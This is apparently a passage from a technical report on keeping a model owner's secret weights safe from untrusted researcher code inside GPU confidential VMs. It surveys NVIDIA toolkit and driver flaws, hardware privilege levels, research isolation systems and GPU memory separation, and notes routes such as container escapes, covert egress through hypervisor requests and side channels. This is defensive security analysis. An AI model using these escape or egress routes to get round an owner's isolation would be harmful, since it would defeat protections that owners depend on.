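CVE-2024-0132 is a race condition in the default configuration of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit (AVID, 2026). The toolkit checks something and then uses it a moment later, when it may have changed. A specially made container image could exploit that gap to access the file system outside the container. CVE-2025-23359 is a similar flaw with the same consequence (AVID, 2026). Both flaws require a crafted image, so a simple precaution is for the owner to build the image in-house and let the researcher supply only scripts.

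CVE-2025-23266 affected hooks, small programs that run while the container starts. According to Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*, an attacker could run code in these hooks with elevated permissions. BeyondMachines reported that the security company Wiz named the flaw "NVIDIAScape". Another race condition in the toolkit followed in 2026, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version.

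The most relevant driver flaw of that year is CVE-2026-24187. The driver could keep using memory after releasing it, which may let an attacker control what the driver finds there. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), NVIDIA rates the attack as low in complexity and possible for a local user with few privileges. This describes researcher code that has been given a GPU device. The record covers the driver for data-center GPUs, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no exploitation when NVIDIA published it. Debian's *CVE-2026-24190* describes another flaw from the same period that is directly relevant to a shared GPU, because it could give a user improper access to GPU resources.

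| Flaw | Affected component | Severity (scores out of 10) | Possible consequence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Container Toolkit up to 1.16.1 | Critical, in Edera's description | Access to files outside the container, code execution | AVID, Edera |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Container Toolkit before 1.17.8 | 9.0, critical | Code execution with elevated permissions | Tenable, BeyondMachines |
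| CVE-2026-24260 | Container Toolkit up to 1.19.0 | 8.5, high | Code execution, higher privileges, altered data | Red Hat, INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-24187 | Linux GPU driver | 8.8, high | Code execution, higher privileges, disclosure of data | MITRE |
| CVE-2026-24190 | Windows and Linux GPU driver | 7.8, high | Improper access to GPU resources, disclosure of data | Debian, ADGM |

Three of the severity ratings come from other organizations. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, published the 2026 toolkit score in *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), and ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial center, hosts a list with the score for the shared-GPU flaw. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* calls the 2024 toolkit flaw critical. Edera sells isolation software, so it has a reason to stress the danger. It also too broadly describes the whole NVIDIA stack as closed source. NVIDIA has published source code for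 its kernel modules, and gVisor's engineers worked from that code.

In these advisories, a container escape reaches the "host". Inside a confidential VM, it reaches the guest, which holds the weights, but not the cloud operator's machine. The GPU driver also runs in the guest kernel (NVIDIA tells operators not to install it on the host), so an attacker who takes over the driver controls the kernel on which every other separation depends.

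New flaws arrive regularly. In 2023 gVisor noted that NVIDIA publishes driver flaws in batches every three to four months, with too little detail to tell how many of them stricter checks on requests would stop. The recent record fits that interval:

- **October 2025:** NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) listed six flaws, one of which could give a user of the Linux driver higher privileges. heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* mentioned no known attacks.
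- **January 2026:** NVIDIA issued another driver update that covered Linux, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (GPU Display Driver) Product January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026).
- **May 2026:** NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws, as reported in TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*, with CVE-2026-24187 the most severe.
- **September 2026:** NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 98 in the GPU driver, 63 of them high in severity and 35 medium.

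The number of flaws found depends partly on how hard people look, so the jump to 114 does not prove that the driver became less safe. Some of the flaws affect only Windows. The only critical one is in the virtual GPU manager, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan eski ekran kartlarına kritik güncelleme*. A confidential VM with a whole GPU to itself does not use that component. Even so, an owner who gives researcher code access to a GPU device should expect exploitable driver flaws to surface during any project longer than a few months.

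OSG advised its sites to first update shared GPU systems and machines with untrusted workloads. An update takes longer in a confidential VM than on an ordinary server because the owner has to approve a new launch measurement. gVisor can delay it further, since it accepts only the exact driver versions added by its developers, who follow the versions available in Google's container service. If NVIDIA releases a fix before gVisor supports the fixed driver, the owner has to suspend research sessions or run them with a known flaw.

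### Researcher code with and without a GPU device

Leaving the GPU device out of the researcher's container removes most of this exposure. The container then does not need the NVIDIA toolkit, and the researcher's code cannot open the driver's device files. Isolation still depends on the guest kernel, on gVisor if the owner uses it, and on how the model server handles messages. The model server still uses the driver on the researcher's behalf, but the server's own code determines which requests the driver receives.

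Without a GPU device, the researcher loses only faster computation on whatever the server sends back. The model runs in another process in both configurations, so a GPU device would give the researcher's code no additional access to the model's internals.

| Research task | Without a GPU device | With a GPU device |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts, running multi-step tests, scoring answers | Yes | Yes |
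| Training a simple classifier on activations | Yes, on the processor | Yes, faster |
| Steering the model with a vector | Yes, if the server applies it | The same |
| Searching for prompts with the help of gradients | Yes, if the server computes them | The same |
| Training a large network on activations | Usually too slow | Yes |
| Testing new GPU code | No | Yes |

Whether a researcher needs a GPU depends on how much activation data they collect and what they train on it. Suppose a model has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer for each token (a word or part of a word), stored at two bytes each. One layer's activations for one token then take up 16 kilobytes. A researcher studying whether a model recognizes tests might collect a single layer's activations at the last token of 10,000 prompts. That is about 164 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can train a linear classifier on it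 quickly. All 80 layers for a million tokens would take up about 1.3 terabytes, and training a large network on that much data calls for a GPU.

NVIDIA supports both configurations in OpenShell, its sandbox for AI agents. In the first, according to NVIDIA's promotional material, the sandboxed program sends requests to a local model server that uses the GPU. In the second, NVIDIA passes the GPU device into the sandbox and keeps the system-call filter and file restrictions on. The security policy stays the same, so NVIDIA argues that adding the device does not weaken the sandbox. But the program can now send requests to the GPU driver, and a flaw in the driver could let it escape whatever the policy specifies. OpenShell itself also needs updates, since the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (August 2026) lists it among the products with vulnerabilities.

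For most evaluations, then, the better starting point is a container run inside gVisor with no GPU device and no network. A researcher who needs a GPU only for speed could work on exported activations in a second confidential VM, where a driver flaw would not expose the weights. A second GPU in the same guest would not provide this protection, because both GPUs would share one driver. If the weights are valuable enough that the owner must plan for a compromised guest kernel, even the container without a GPU device is inadequate, and the owner needs a boundary outside that kernel's control.

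## Hardware privilege levels inside a confidential virtual machine

A guest kernel controls access to memory through its page tables. AMD, Intel and Arm have each added a second set of permissions, which the processor checks on every access and the guest kernel cannot override. The program that sets these permissions starts before the kernel. If it denies the kernel access to the pages that contain the weights, researcher code that takes over the kernel still cannot read them.

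The best-known research systems of this kind protect programs that run on the CPU. A model's weights stay in GPU memory during the session, so the model owner also has to decide where the GPU driver runs.

### AMD's four levels

AMD calls its version virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs). They run from level 0, the most privileged, to level 3, and they work alongside the processor's older separation between the kernel and ordinary programs. A kernel at level 3 still manages its own programs, but it can use only the memory that a more privileged level has granted it.

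The permissions are part of the reverse map table, which records who owns each page of physical memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, explains how they work:

1. Each table entry has four sets of permissions, one per level. A set can allow that level to read, write or execute the page.
2. When the guest accepts a page from the hypervisor, level 0 gets full access and the other levels get none.
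3. Level 0 grants access to lower levels with an instruction called `RMPADJUST`. Level 1 can do the same for levels 2 and 3. No level can raise its own permissions or grant a right that it lacks.
4. Every virtual CPU runs at one level, which determines the memory it can access.

Each virtual CPU has a fixed privilege level, so moving between levels means switching to another virtual CPU. The guest requests the switch from the hypervisor, which can block it but cannot read the saved registers. *Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) reports a measured average of 7,135 processor cycles per switch, or about 2.4 microseconds at 3 GHz. A normal exit from a virtual machine without AMD's protections took about 1,100 cycles.

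AMD's framework for software at level 0 is the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), which *The Road to Trust* (2024) describes as a small piece of code that provides security services to the rest of the guest. One such service is a virtual TPM. *Trusted in-guest Hypervisor Services with the Secure VM Service Module* (Rödel, 2023) also lists live migration and the storage of firmware settings. Without an SVSM, according to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), the entire guest can run unmodified at level 0, in which case the levels do not isolate any part of the guest from the rest.

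The owner also needs proof that the right program is running at level 0. *SoK* notes that AMD's launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, so the level 0 program (the monitor) has to be part of the measured image. Ahmad and colleagues include theirs in the boot image. They also make use of the attestation report, which includes the privilege level of the software that requested it. A key service could therefore refuse to send the model key to the researcher's level. This would prevent researcher code from using a report to pass as the model server, even if that code had root at its own level.

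### Intel's nested guests and Arm's planes

Intel added a similar feature, TD partitioning, in TDX 1.5. Trust domain, or TD, is Intel's name for a confidential VM. One controlling guest, L1, runs other guests, called L2, inside the same confidential VM. Intel (2026) defines the interface in its TD partitioning specification. According to *TD Partitioning*, a developer's notes on the feature, L1 can have up to three L2 guests.

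All of these guests share one range of memory addresses. L1 gives a nested guest access to a page by adding a "page alias", which has its own read, write and execute attributes, so the same page can be writable for one guest and inaccessible to another. L1 enters a nested guest through the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected processor mode, without relaying the step through the host's hypervisor as AMD processors require.

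The nested guests have to trust L1, which also handles attestation. If the model owner runs its own Linux system as L1, the researcher can't hide anything from the owner. It would be fairer to use a small L1 that both parties have inspected and run the owner's and researcher's systems as separate nested guests.

Arm's version divides a confidential VM, which Arm calls a realm, into planes. Arm defines planes in the specification for its Realm Management Monitor, the firmware that manages realms. Plane 0 controls the other planes and their access to memory, much as L1 does on Intel processors. Veil and Cabin run on AMD processors and Erebor's prototype runs on Intel processors, so their performance figures do not apply to planes.

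### Veil: protecting a program from its kernel

Ahmad and colleagues designed Veil on the assumption that an attacker will eventually take over the guest kernel, which is the situation the model owner fears. Veil puts its monitor at AMD's privilege level 0 and a few protected services at level 1. Sensitive programs run at level 2 in enclaves, which are memory regions that the kernel cannot read. Linux and all ordinary programs run at level 3.

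The monitor and services have about 4,100 lines of code in total, compared with more than 31 million for Linux. Ahmad and colleagues tested the protection with two attacks from the guest kernel, first trying to overwrite the monitor's page tables and then the code of a protected kernel module. The virtual machine halted both times.

Programs that used none of Veil's services slowed by less than 2%. Five programs that ran in enclaves slowed by 4.9% to 63.9%. Most of this slowdown came from leaving the enclave, which a program has to do for every system call because the kernel is outside. A program that mostly computes would slow down less than a busy database.

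Veil would protect a model owner's weights from researcher code. The model server and weights would be in an enclave, with researcher code and the guest kernel at level 3. But the prototype's enclaves run a single thread, support only 96 system calls, and do not support the `ioctl` calls that NVIDIA's driver needs.

Adding `ioctl` would not be enough to protect the weights, because NVIDIA's driver would still run in the untrusted kernel. The model server must pass the weights to the driver unencrypted, so a compromised kernel could read them. Veil's monitor also lacks the cryptography for measuring enclaves and communicating with a remote user, and the owner would need both functions before sending a key.

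### Cabin and Erebor: confining a program

Cabin, a research system from 2024, uses AMD's levels in the other direction, by moving untrusted programs to a less privileged level. It puts a small substitute kernel between them and the real guest kernel, and the substitute forwards requests it cannot handle to the real one. Cabin slowed two sets of processor benchmarks by about 5% on average.

Cabin's design is close to what a model owner wants, because the GPU driver, the model server and the guest kernel would all have more privilege than the researcher code. Its weakness is that it forwards some requests from that code to the real kernel, where, as with gVisor, a hostile request could trigger a flaw. Cabin would make such an attack harder, but the security of the weights would still depend on the guest kernel handling those requests correctly.

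*Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) protects private data from the program that processes it. In its scenario, a client sends medical or financial records to a company's service in a confidential VM. The company supplies both the program and the operating system, and either could leak the records. Erebor lets the program compute on the records but blocks every way of sending them to anyone except the client.

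Erebor separates its monitor from the guest kernel without using hardware privilege levels. Both run at the same level, but Erebor prevents the kernel from running certain instructions, such as those that control the page tables or expose memory to the host. The monitor loads first, so the launch measurement covers it. It then scans the kernel for the forbidden instructions and starts the kernel only if it finds none. To perform one of these operations, the kernel must call the monitor, which checks the request. Intel's memory protection keys stop the kernel from reading or changing the monitor's memory.

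Once the client's data arrives, the monitor kills the sandbox if the program tries to make a system call. A library inside the sandbox provides files and threads instead. Results leave only through an encrypted channel from the monitor to the client. The monitor pads them to a fixed length so that their size reveals nothing, and erases the sandbox's memory at the end.

Erebor's monitor has fewer than 5,000 lines of code. Five realistic workloads ran 4.5% to 13.2% slower under Erebor. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, running on the CPU, slowed the most. Erebor also slows programs outside the sandbox. In one test, page faults took 3.8 times as long.

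A model owner could take the client's place, with the weights as the private data and researcher code as the untrusted program. The code could then read the weights but not send them out. However, all results would go to the owner, and somebody would have to decide which ones the researcher may have.

Erebor would need changes before it could protect model weights from researcher code in a GPU confidential virtual machine. In the Llama test, the secret was the user's prompt, and the weights were in memory that several sandboxes can share. Zhang and colleagues assume that this memory contains no secrets. They also exclude accelerators such as GPUs, and their prototype disables loadable kernel modules, which Linux normally uses to load NVIDIA's driver.

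| System | What it protects | Hostile party | Slowdown | Use for secret weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veil | A sensitive program and its data | Guest kernel | 4.9–63.9% in enclaves | Protects the right side, but leaves the GPU driver in the untrusted kernel |
| Cabin | Guest kernel and other programs | Confined program | About 5% on average | Protects the right side, but some requests reach the guest kernel |
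| Erebor | Private data | Program and guest kernel | 4.5–13.2% | Suits code that must read the weights, if the owner controls the results; no GPU support |

### Later systems

NestedSGX, the system described in *The Road to Trust*, also uses AMD's privilege levels to create enclaves inside a confidential VM. These enclaves resemble those of SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting part of a program. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) continues this line of work.

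Zhang and colleagues point out that Veil and NestedSGX trust the program inside the enclave, and that this program can send out any data through system calls. That trust is acceptable if the program is the owner's model server, but putting researcher code in the same enclave as the weights would be a mistake.

*PS-UIE* (2026) uses AMD's privilege levels to check the integrity of the programs that run in a confidential VM. It keeps a virtual TPM at level 0, where the guest kernel cannot alter measurements already recorded. This gives the owner better evidence of which programs ran, but it would not stop an approved program from reading the weights.

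*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* adds a "Commitment Manifest" through which the parties agree on rules. The manifest lists the datasets and code in a confidential VM, specifies which participant may access which inputs and outputs, and becomes part of the machine's attested state. A model owner and a researcher could use one to record that the researcher may receive activations but not weights. The machine would still need something to enforce that rule against hostile code, such as a monitor above both kernels.

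### Which level must own the GPU driver

NVIDIA's driver holds the GPU session keys and controls access to GPU memory, so anyone who controls the driver can make the GPU copy the weights into ordinary memory. The driver therefore has to run at or above the model server's privilege level, and the researcher's kernel has to run below both.

The GPU driver should run at level 1 rather than level 0, so that a small monitor can be the only software at level 0. The driver is a large kernel module that needs Linux underneath it, so running it at level 0 would put an entire operating system there.

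AMD's per-level permissions cover pages of main memory, so they would protect the driver's session keys and any copy of the weights in the model server's memory. GPU memory needs separate protection. On an H100, the GPU's firewall should help, because the processor reaches the GPU over the same PCIe link whichever software is running. Without the session keys, the researcher's kernel would have roughly the same access to GPU memory as the host.

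NVIDIA built that firewall to block the host, so an owner should test it from the researcher's privilege level before relying on it. Gu and colleagues found that the firewall leaves some registers readable. Blackwell GPUs need further checks when they use encryption on the link itself, because the GPU might then accept commands from any software in the confidential VM. If it does, the processor would have to block the researcher's kernel from accessing the GPU's registers.

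Veil, Cabin and Erebor do not cover NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, so they offer no evidence on these points. No published system appears to put the GPU driver and a researcher's kernel at different privilege levels of one confidential VM.

### A layout with two kernels

On an AMD processor, the owner could arrange the machine as follows:

| Level | Software | Memory it can read |
|---|---|---|
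| 0 | Small monitor | Everything |
| 1 | Owner's Linux, NVIDIA driver, model server | Its own pages and a message buffer |
| 2 | Researcher's Linux and code | Its own pages and the same message buffer |
| 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

A session would go through these steps:

1. The host starts the confidential VM from an image that contains the monitor. All memory belongs to level 0 at first.
2. The monitor grants memory to level 1 and starts the owner's Linux there. The NVIDIA driver opens its session with the GPU.
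3. The model server requests an attestation report, which states that the request came from level 1. The key service checks this and sends the model key. The server loads the weights and erases the key.
4. The monitor grants a separate set of pages to level 2 and starts the researcher's kernel.
5. Researcher code puts a request in the message buffer. The model server runs the model and puts the permitted activations in the same buffer.

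The researcher could have root at level 2. They could then install system packages, load kernel modules or try a modified kernel without the owner having to approve a new launch measurement for the parts that protect the weights. Exploiting a flaw in the researcher's kernel would give the researcher's code access only to what the researcher already controls.

The monitor could also protect the researcher from the owner. AMD's table has separate permissions for each level, so level 0 can give level 2 access to a page and deny it to level 1. The model server would still receive every prompt, because it needs the prompts to run the model. The researcher's analysis code and unused test questions could stay private, but the researcher would have to trust the monitor.

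Switching between levels would add little delay. A thousand switches would take about 2.4 milliseconds at the speed Ahmad and colleagues measured. The owner could avoid most switches by giving each level its own virtual CPUs, so that both kernels run at the same time and poll the message buffer. Ahmad and colleagues rejected this fixed division as wasteful for general use, but a GPU server with dozens of processor cores can probably spare a few.

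In this layout, researcher code has no GPU. Its GPU programs could run through the owner's driver, but they would need to be validated first. A second GPU with its own driver at level 2 might be safer because the two kernels would not share a driver, but this also needs testing.

Hostile code could still send malformed messages to the model server or look for a flaw in the monitor, which has to handle some requests from the researcher's kernel. The monitor is small enough to review thoroughly, but the model server is larger and harder to check.

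The researcher's kernel can also communicate with the host without using the owner's network connection, because a guest kernel passes information to the hypervisor in normal operation. The monitor can refuse to let level 2 share more memory with the host, but a hostile kernel could still encode data in the requests it makes. If the researcher and the cloud operator worked together, they could get activations out without the owner's approval. The levels would keep the weights unreadable, but they would not reliably limit egress.

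Side channels are another risk, because programs on the same processor can sometimes infer each other's secrets from the timing of shared parts such as caches. Ahmad and colleagues exclude these attacks from scope, and Zhang and colleagues leave them to additional defenses. The weights are too large to extract quickly this way. The model key is a more realistic target, which is a good reason to erase it before the researcher's kernel starts. Running the two privilege levels on separate physical cores would also help, although the host controls which cores they use.

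### Who controls the levels in the cloud

The layout requires a server on which the customer can choose the program at the top level. Some cloud providers put their own program there, called a paravisor, which adapts an ordinary operating system to the confidential VM and provides services such as a virtual TPM. Zhang and colleagues avoid AMD's levels partly because a customer would need the provider's help to install a different monitor.

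Microsoft's Azure is the clearest example of a cloud that runs its own software at the top level. That software, a paravisor, is open source under the name OpenHCL, so customers can inspect the published code, but Azure decides what runs there. Azure also rents out confidential VMs with H100 GPUs. If the paravisor also runs at the top level on those VMs, NVIDIA's driver already works from a lower level in a commercial service, which would support putting the driver at level 1.

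A cloud without a paravisor still might not let the customer use the privilege levels, because the hypervisor has to keep a separate saved state for each level and switch between them. Ahmad and colleagues added about 400 lines to Linux's KVM hypervisor for this. Google Cloud also offers AMD confidential VMs, but its hypervisor might not run a customer's monitor with two kernels below it. The owner needs the provider to confirm support for the full arrangement, including the GPU.

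A rented physical server avoids the problem if its owner or a partner can install the hypervisor. The hypervisor can remain untrusted because the processor still encrypts the confidential VM's memory and the attestation report still identifies the monitor. Erebor needs no changes to the hypervisor or the paravisor. Zhang and colleagues ran it in an ordinary virtual machine to check that it could work under a paravisor, but left a full test for later.

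## Sharing one GPU between the model and researcher code

In the two-kernel layout, the researcher's programs have no GPU. If they need one and the confidential VM has only one, they must share it with the model server, whose weights stay in GPU memory throughout the session. An NVIDIA GPU can separate two programs' memory, but the separation depends on page tables that the guest's driver writes. Confidential mode does not make these page tables more reliable, and NVIDIA does not support its hardware partitioning feature in that mode.

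### Contexts and page tables

A program must create a context before it can use the GPU through CUDA. A context is roughly the GPU's version of a process, with its own memory addresses, loaded GPU code and queues for sending work. Programmers call a function that runs on the GPU a "kernel", but "GPU function" is clearer here because it avoids confusion with the unrelated guest kernel.

The GPU separates two contexts as follows:

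1. The model server asks the driver for memory. The driver chooses some physical GPU memory and adds it to the page tables of the server's context.
2. The researcher code creates its own context, whose page tables have no entries for the server's memory.
3. When a GPU function reads an address, the GPU looks it up in the page tables of the context that is running.
4. If it finds no entry, the read fails and the driver shuts down that context.

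Researcher code could therefore learn the exact address of the weights in the server's context and still be unable to read them, because in its own context the same address is either unmapped or maps to its own data.

This protection fails if an attacker takes over the driver, which has a long record of flaws. It also doesn't apply within a process, because Python libraries in one process normally share a single context. If an interpretability tool launches a GPU function inside the model server, that function can read every address the server can.

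By default, the GPU alternates between two contexts when both have work to do. At each switch, it saves one context's registers and on-chip memory and restores the other's. It leaves the contents of main memory in place, so the weights are still there while the researcher's function runs, and only the page tables keep that function from reading them.

An owner who does not intend to share the GPU can set it to accept contexts from only one process. This helps prevent mistakes, but a program with access to the device files can still send requests to the driver.

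### Running at the same time and passing memory

Taking turns wastes capacity if neither program can fill the GPU alone. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run functions on the GPU at the same time. On GPUs older than the Volta generation of 2017, all programs using MPS shared one address space and could read each other's memory. Volta and newer GPUs give each program separate page tables, but some faults in one program still end the others' work. NVIDIA built MPS for processes that cooperate, and by default it serves one Linux account at a time, which conflicts with giving the researcher code its own account.

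MPS is not available in confidential mode. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) said a later release might enable it. NVIDIA's operations guide from that autumn lists MPS as unsupported and does not repeat the suggestion.

Programs can also share GPU memory deliberately. The model server gets a handle to a piece of memory from CUDA and sends the handle to the researcher code, which opens it. The driver then adds the same physical memory to the page tables of the researcher code's context. CUDA's older sharing functions may expose neighboring data from the same block of memory. Newer functions let a developer create an allocation specifically for sharing and pass it through a local socket as a file descriptor. The server can put only approved activations in that allocation. According to NVIDIA, importing such an allocation works normally in a confidential VM with one GPU.

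The server should also treat everything in the shared allocation as untrusted, because the researcher code may be able to write to it. If the server puts activations there and later reads them back to continue running the model, the researcher code could change them first. It is safer for the server to copy activations into the shared memory and never read that copy back.

### Memory left over from another program

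The driver must erase GPU memory freed by the model server before giving it to the researcher code, because CUDA does not guarantee that newly allocated memory is cleared. In the 2010s, researchers recovered other programs' leftover data from NVIDIA GPUs. In 2024, the security company Trail of Bits found a leak through on-chip memory in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but not in NVIDIA's.

Confidential mode guarantees erasure only when the GPU resets. Nertney says the reset blocks access to GPU memory until the firmware has scrubbed it, and that the firmware also clears registers and on-chip memory. This erasure protects one customer's data from the next customer. A new encrypted session between the driver and the GPU requires such a reset, so NVIDIA tells users to keep the driver loaded even when no program is using the GPU. No reset occurs between the model server and researcher code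 while they run side by side, so their separation depends on the driver's ordinary clearing.

PyTorch keeps freed memory in a cache for reuse, so code in the same process can receive that memory with the old contents still in it. The model server should therefore overwrite unapproved activations and spare copies of the weights before it frees them, even if the driver would erase them later.

### What confidential mode changes

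The weights are plaintext inside the GPU's protected region, so encryption does not separate the model from the researcher code. When a GPU function reads the weights, the hardware checks for a page-table entry but requires no key.

Some NVIDIA cards encrypt their memory. On the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, the memory chips are outside the processor's package, so NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to them. This should stop someone from reading the weights by probing the circuit board. It does not protect one program from another, because the GPU decrypts the data for any read that the page tables allow.

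Confidential mode restricts which CUDA features a program can use. The table summarizes the restrictions that matter most for a research session, as NVIDIA lists them for a VM with one GPU and for Hopper's eight-GPU mode.

| Feature | One GPU | Eight Hopper GPUs | Effect on a research session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing memory handles with the older functions | Supported | Blocked | With eight GPUs, activations need another route, such as CPU memory |
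| Importing an allocation made for sharing | Supported | Copies can fail if the importing process cannot see the GPU that holds the data | The owner has to test it for each set-up |
| MPS | Blocked | Blocked | The two programs take turns |
| Multi-Instance GPU | Blocked | Blocked | No hardware partition between the two programs |
| Registering existing CPU memory for fast transfers | Blocked | Blocked | Some data-loading and offloading tools need changes |
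| Sharing memory with graphics software or other external resources | Blocked | Blocked | Little, since few evaluations need it |
| Profiling tools such as Nsight Systems | Blocked | Blocked | Researchers have to tune GPU code elsewhere |

Most of these restrictions protect the boundary around the confidential VM or follow from how encrypted transfers work. For example, NVIDIA explains that programs cannot pass memory handles out of the trusted boundary. The model server and the researcher code are both inside that boundary, so the rule does not stop them from passing handles to each other.

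Researchers who need a profiler could use NVIDIA's development mode, which keeps the encrypted paths on but restores access to the GPU's performance counters. NVIDIA says that attestation fails for a GPU in this mode, so the owner's key service should refuse to release real weights to it. A sensible arrangement is to tune code in development mode with random weights of the same size, then run the finished code in the protected machine.

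Simple timing measurements have also been unreliable. CUDA programs often measure how long GPU work takes by recording two events and subtracting their timestamps. In 2025 NVIDIA warned that the result was inaccurate in confidential mode. The August 2026 driver release adds synchronization to correct it, so a researcher comparing the speed of two methods should check the driver version first.

Researcher code with GPU access could also interrupt the model server. Confidential mode limits the number of contexts because the GPU has a limited number of secure copy channels. If the researcher code opened too many contexts, the model server might not get one when it restarted. Hopper's eight-GPU mode also limits the number of encrypted transfers. Each transfer uses a value that must not repeat under the same key, and NVIDIA warns that transfers fail when these values run out. Since programs on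 a copy engine share its keys, heavy copying by the researcher code would use up the model server's supply too. The owner can get new keys only by shutting down the confidential VM and launching it again. Neither problem reveals the weights, but both are reasons to limit how much the researcher code can copy and how many processes it can start.

Timing side channels are also possible on a shared GPU. According to Nertney, confidential mode disables the performance counters partly to remove one source of side-channel information.

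### Multi-Instance GPU

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one NVIDIA GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own computing units, share of memory, and paths through the cache and memory controllers. A program in one partition has no path to the memory of another, even when both partitions are in use at the same time. This isolation is stronger than separating contexts with page tables alone, and MIG looks like the obvious way to share one GPU between the model and researcher code.

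NVIDIA originally planned to let confidential virtual machines use part of a GPU. In the 2023 whitepaper, Nertney listed three ways to give GPUs to virtual machines (one GPU, several GPUs, or part of a GPU), mapped all three to confidential mode, and promised that every H100 would support them. The 2025 edition, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, describes only whole GPUs, each assigned to a single virtual machine.

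A user on NVIDIA's developer forum noticed the change and asked whether several confidential tenants could still share a GPU (*Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*). Another participant suggested the hardware might support this through MIG. The user had been unable to reproduce such a set-up and asked for instructions, but the other participant had never tried it.

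Independent testing also found MIG unavailable. The security company CENSUS examined confidential VMs with H100 GPUs and Intel processors on Google Cloud, which it could use through a private preview. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) lists the missing feature among the platform's limitations. A preview from April 2025 says little about the product today, but NVIDIA's later documents agree with it. The operations guide lists MIG as unsupported, and the documentation for the confidential container design that NVIDIA released in May 2026 states that "MIG and vGPU are not supported in CC mode". (vGPU is NVIDIA's software for giving several virtual machines a share of one GPU.)

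The newest driver release notes, NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), cover the driver released on August 3. They list the fix for event timing in confidential mode but do not mention MIG in that mode. A model owner should therefore assume that MIG is still unavailable and check the notes for each new release.

If NVIDIA did add support, the benefit would depend on whether the partitions shared a virtual machine. The first whitepaper's plan was to give them to different virtual machines. Each machine would then have its own guest kernel and driver, so taking over the researcher's driver would not give control of the model owner's. If both partitions were in the same virtual machine, one driver would manage both, and a flaw in it could still expose the weights.

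MIG would also leave less room for the model. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, the largest partition smaller than the whole GPU has 40 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, about 20 billion weights would fill it. Partitions on different GPUs cannot exchange data directly, so MIG would not suit a large model spread over eight GPUs.

### Checking GPU functions before they run

A model owner could also check the researcher's GPU functions and run only those that stay within permitted memory. This check matters most when the functions run in the same context as the weights, because page tables give no protection there. When the contexts are separate, the check could add a second layer of protection.

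Honeycomb, a research system from 2023, does most of its checking before a function runs. Suppose a function adds two arrays of 4-byte numbers, and each GPU thread handles one position. If the program launches *B* blocks of *T* threads, the highest position is *BT* − 1, so the function touches at most 4*BT* bytes of each array. Honeycomb's validator derives such limits from the function's machine code. At launch, a small trusted monitor checks that the arrays are large enough, and the function then runs without checking every access.

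This method fails when an address depends on data. For example, a language model uses each input token's number to look up a row in a table. The validator cannot determine that number in advance, and Honeycomb refuses functions it cannot prove safe, so the developer has to make the function check for and reject numbers beyond the end of the table.

Honeycomb's developers built it for AMD GPUs and tested it on a consumer graphics card. They reported about 2% overhead on two language models, BERT and NanoGPT. Both are small compared with the models that need this kind of protection, though large models spend most of their time in similar matrix operations. Honeycomb also aims to protect programs from a hostile operating system and GPU driver, which is more than the model owner needs from a code checker.

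Guardian, a 2024 system, changes the researcher's GPU functions so that they cannot access memory outside their own partition. It works on PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate code, which the driver translates into machine code for a particular GPU. All programs send their GPU work to one trusted process, which assigns each program a partition and adds instructions before every memory access to keep it within that partition.

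Those instructions force each address into the partition. If the partition starts at *S* and has a size of 2^*k* bytes, with *S* a multiple of that size, Guardian replaces an address *a* with

*a*′ = *S* + (*a* mod 2^*k*)

An address already inside the partition stays the same, and any other address wraps around into it. The GPU can do this with two bit operations, which take much less computation than comparing the address with two limits. The disadvantage is that a faulty function reads or overwrites the researcher's own data instead of crashing, and this may spoil the results without warning.

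Guardian also checks requests to copy memory, since a program could otherwise use CUDA to copy the weights without running any function of its own. In tests with Caffe and PyTorch on NVIDIA Ampere cards, such as the RTX A4000, Guardian added between 4% and 12% overhead, averaging 9%. In the model owner's case, only the researcher's functions would need the extra instructions, so the model would run at full speed.

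GPUShield, a 2022 design, would put bounds checks in the GPU's hardware, so using it would require new chips. Its reported overhead is less than 1%, but that figure comes from a simulator.

These systems can confine an analysis function to a buffer of activations, but none of them can judge what the function does with data it is allowed to read. If an experiment gives a function access to the weights, a bounds check will not stop the function from copying them into its results.

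### What PyTorch on current GPUs would require

Guardian has already run PyTorch, so it is closer to practical use than Honeycomb. But an Ampere card without confidential mode is a different target from an H100 or B200 in a confidential VM, and PyTorch now gets its GPU functions from several sources. A checker would have to cover all of them:

- functions compiled into PyTorch itself
- functions in NVIDIA's closed-source libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix operations
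- functions that PyTorch's compiler generates while the researcher's program runs
- functions that researchers write themselves, often in a language called Triton

Some of these functions are created only while the program is running, so a one-time scan of the installed software would miss them. The checker has to run at the point where code is loaded onto the GPU and check new functions quickly enough that researchers do not wait long after every change.

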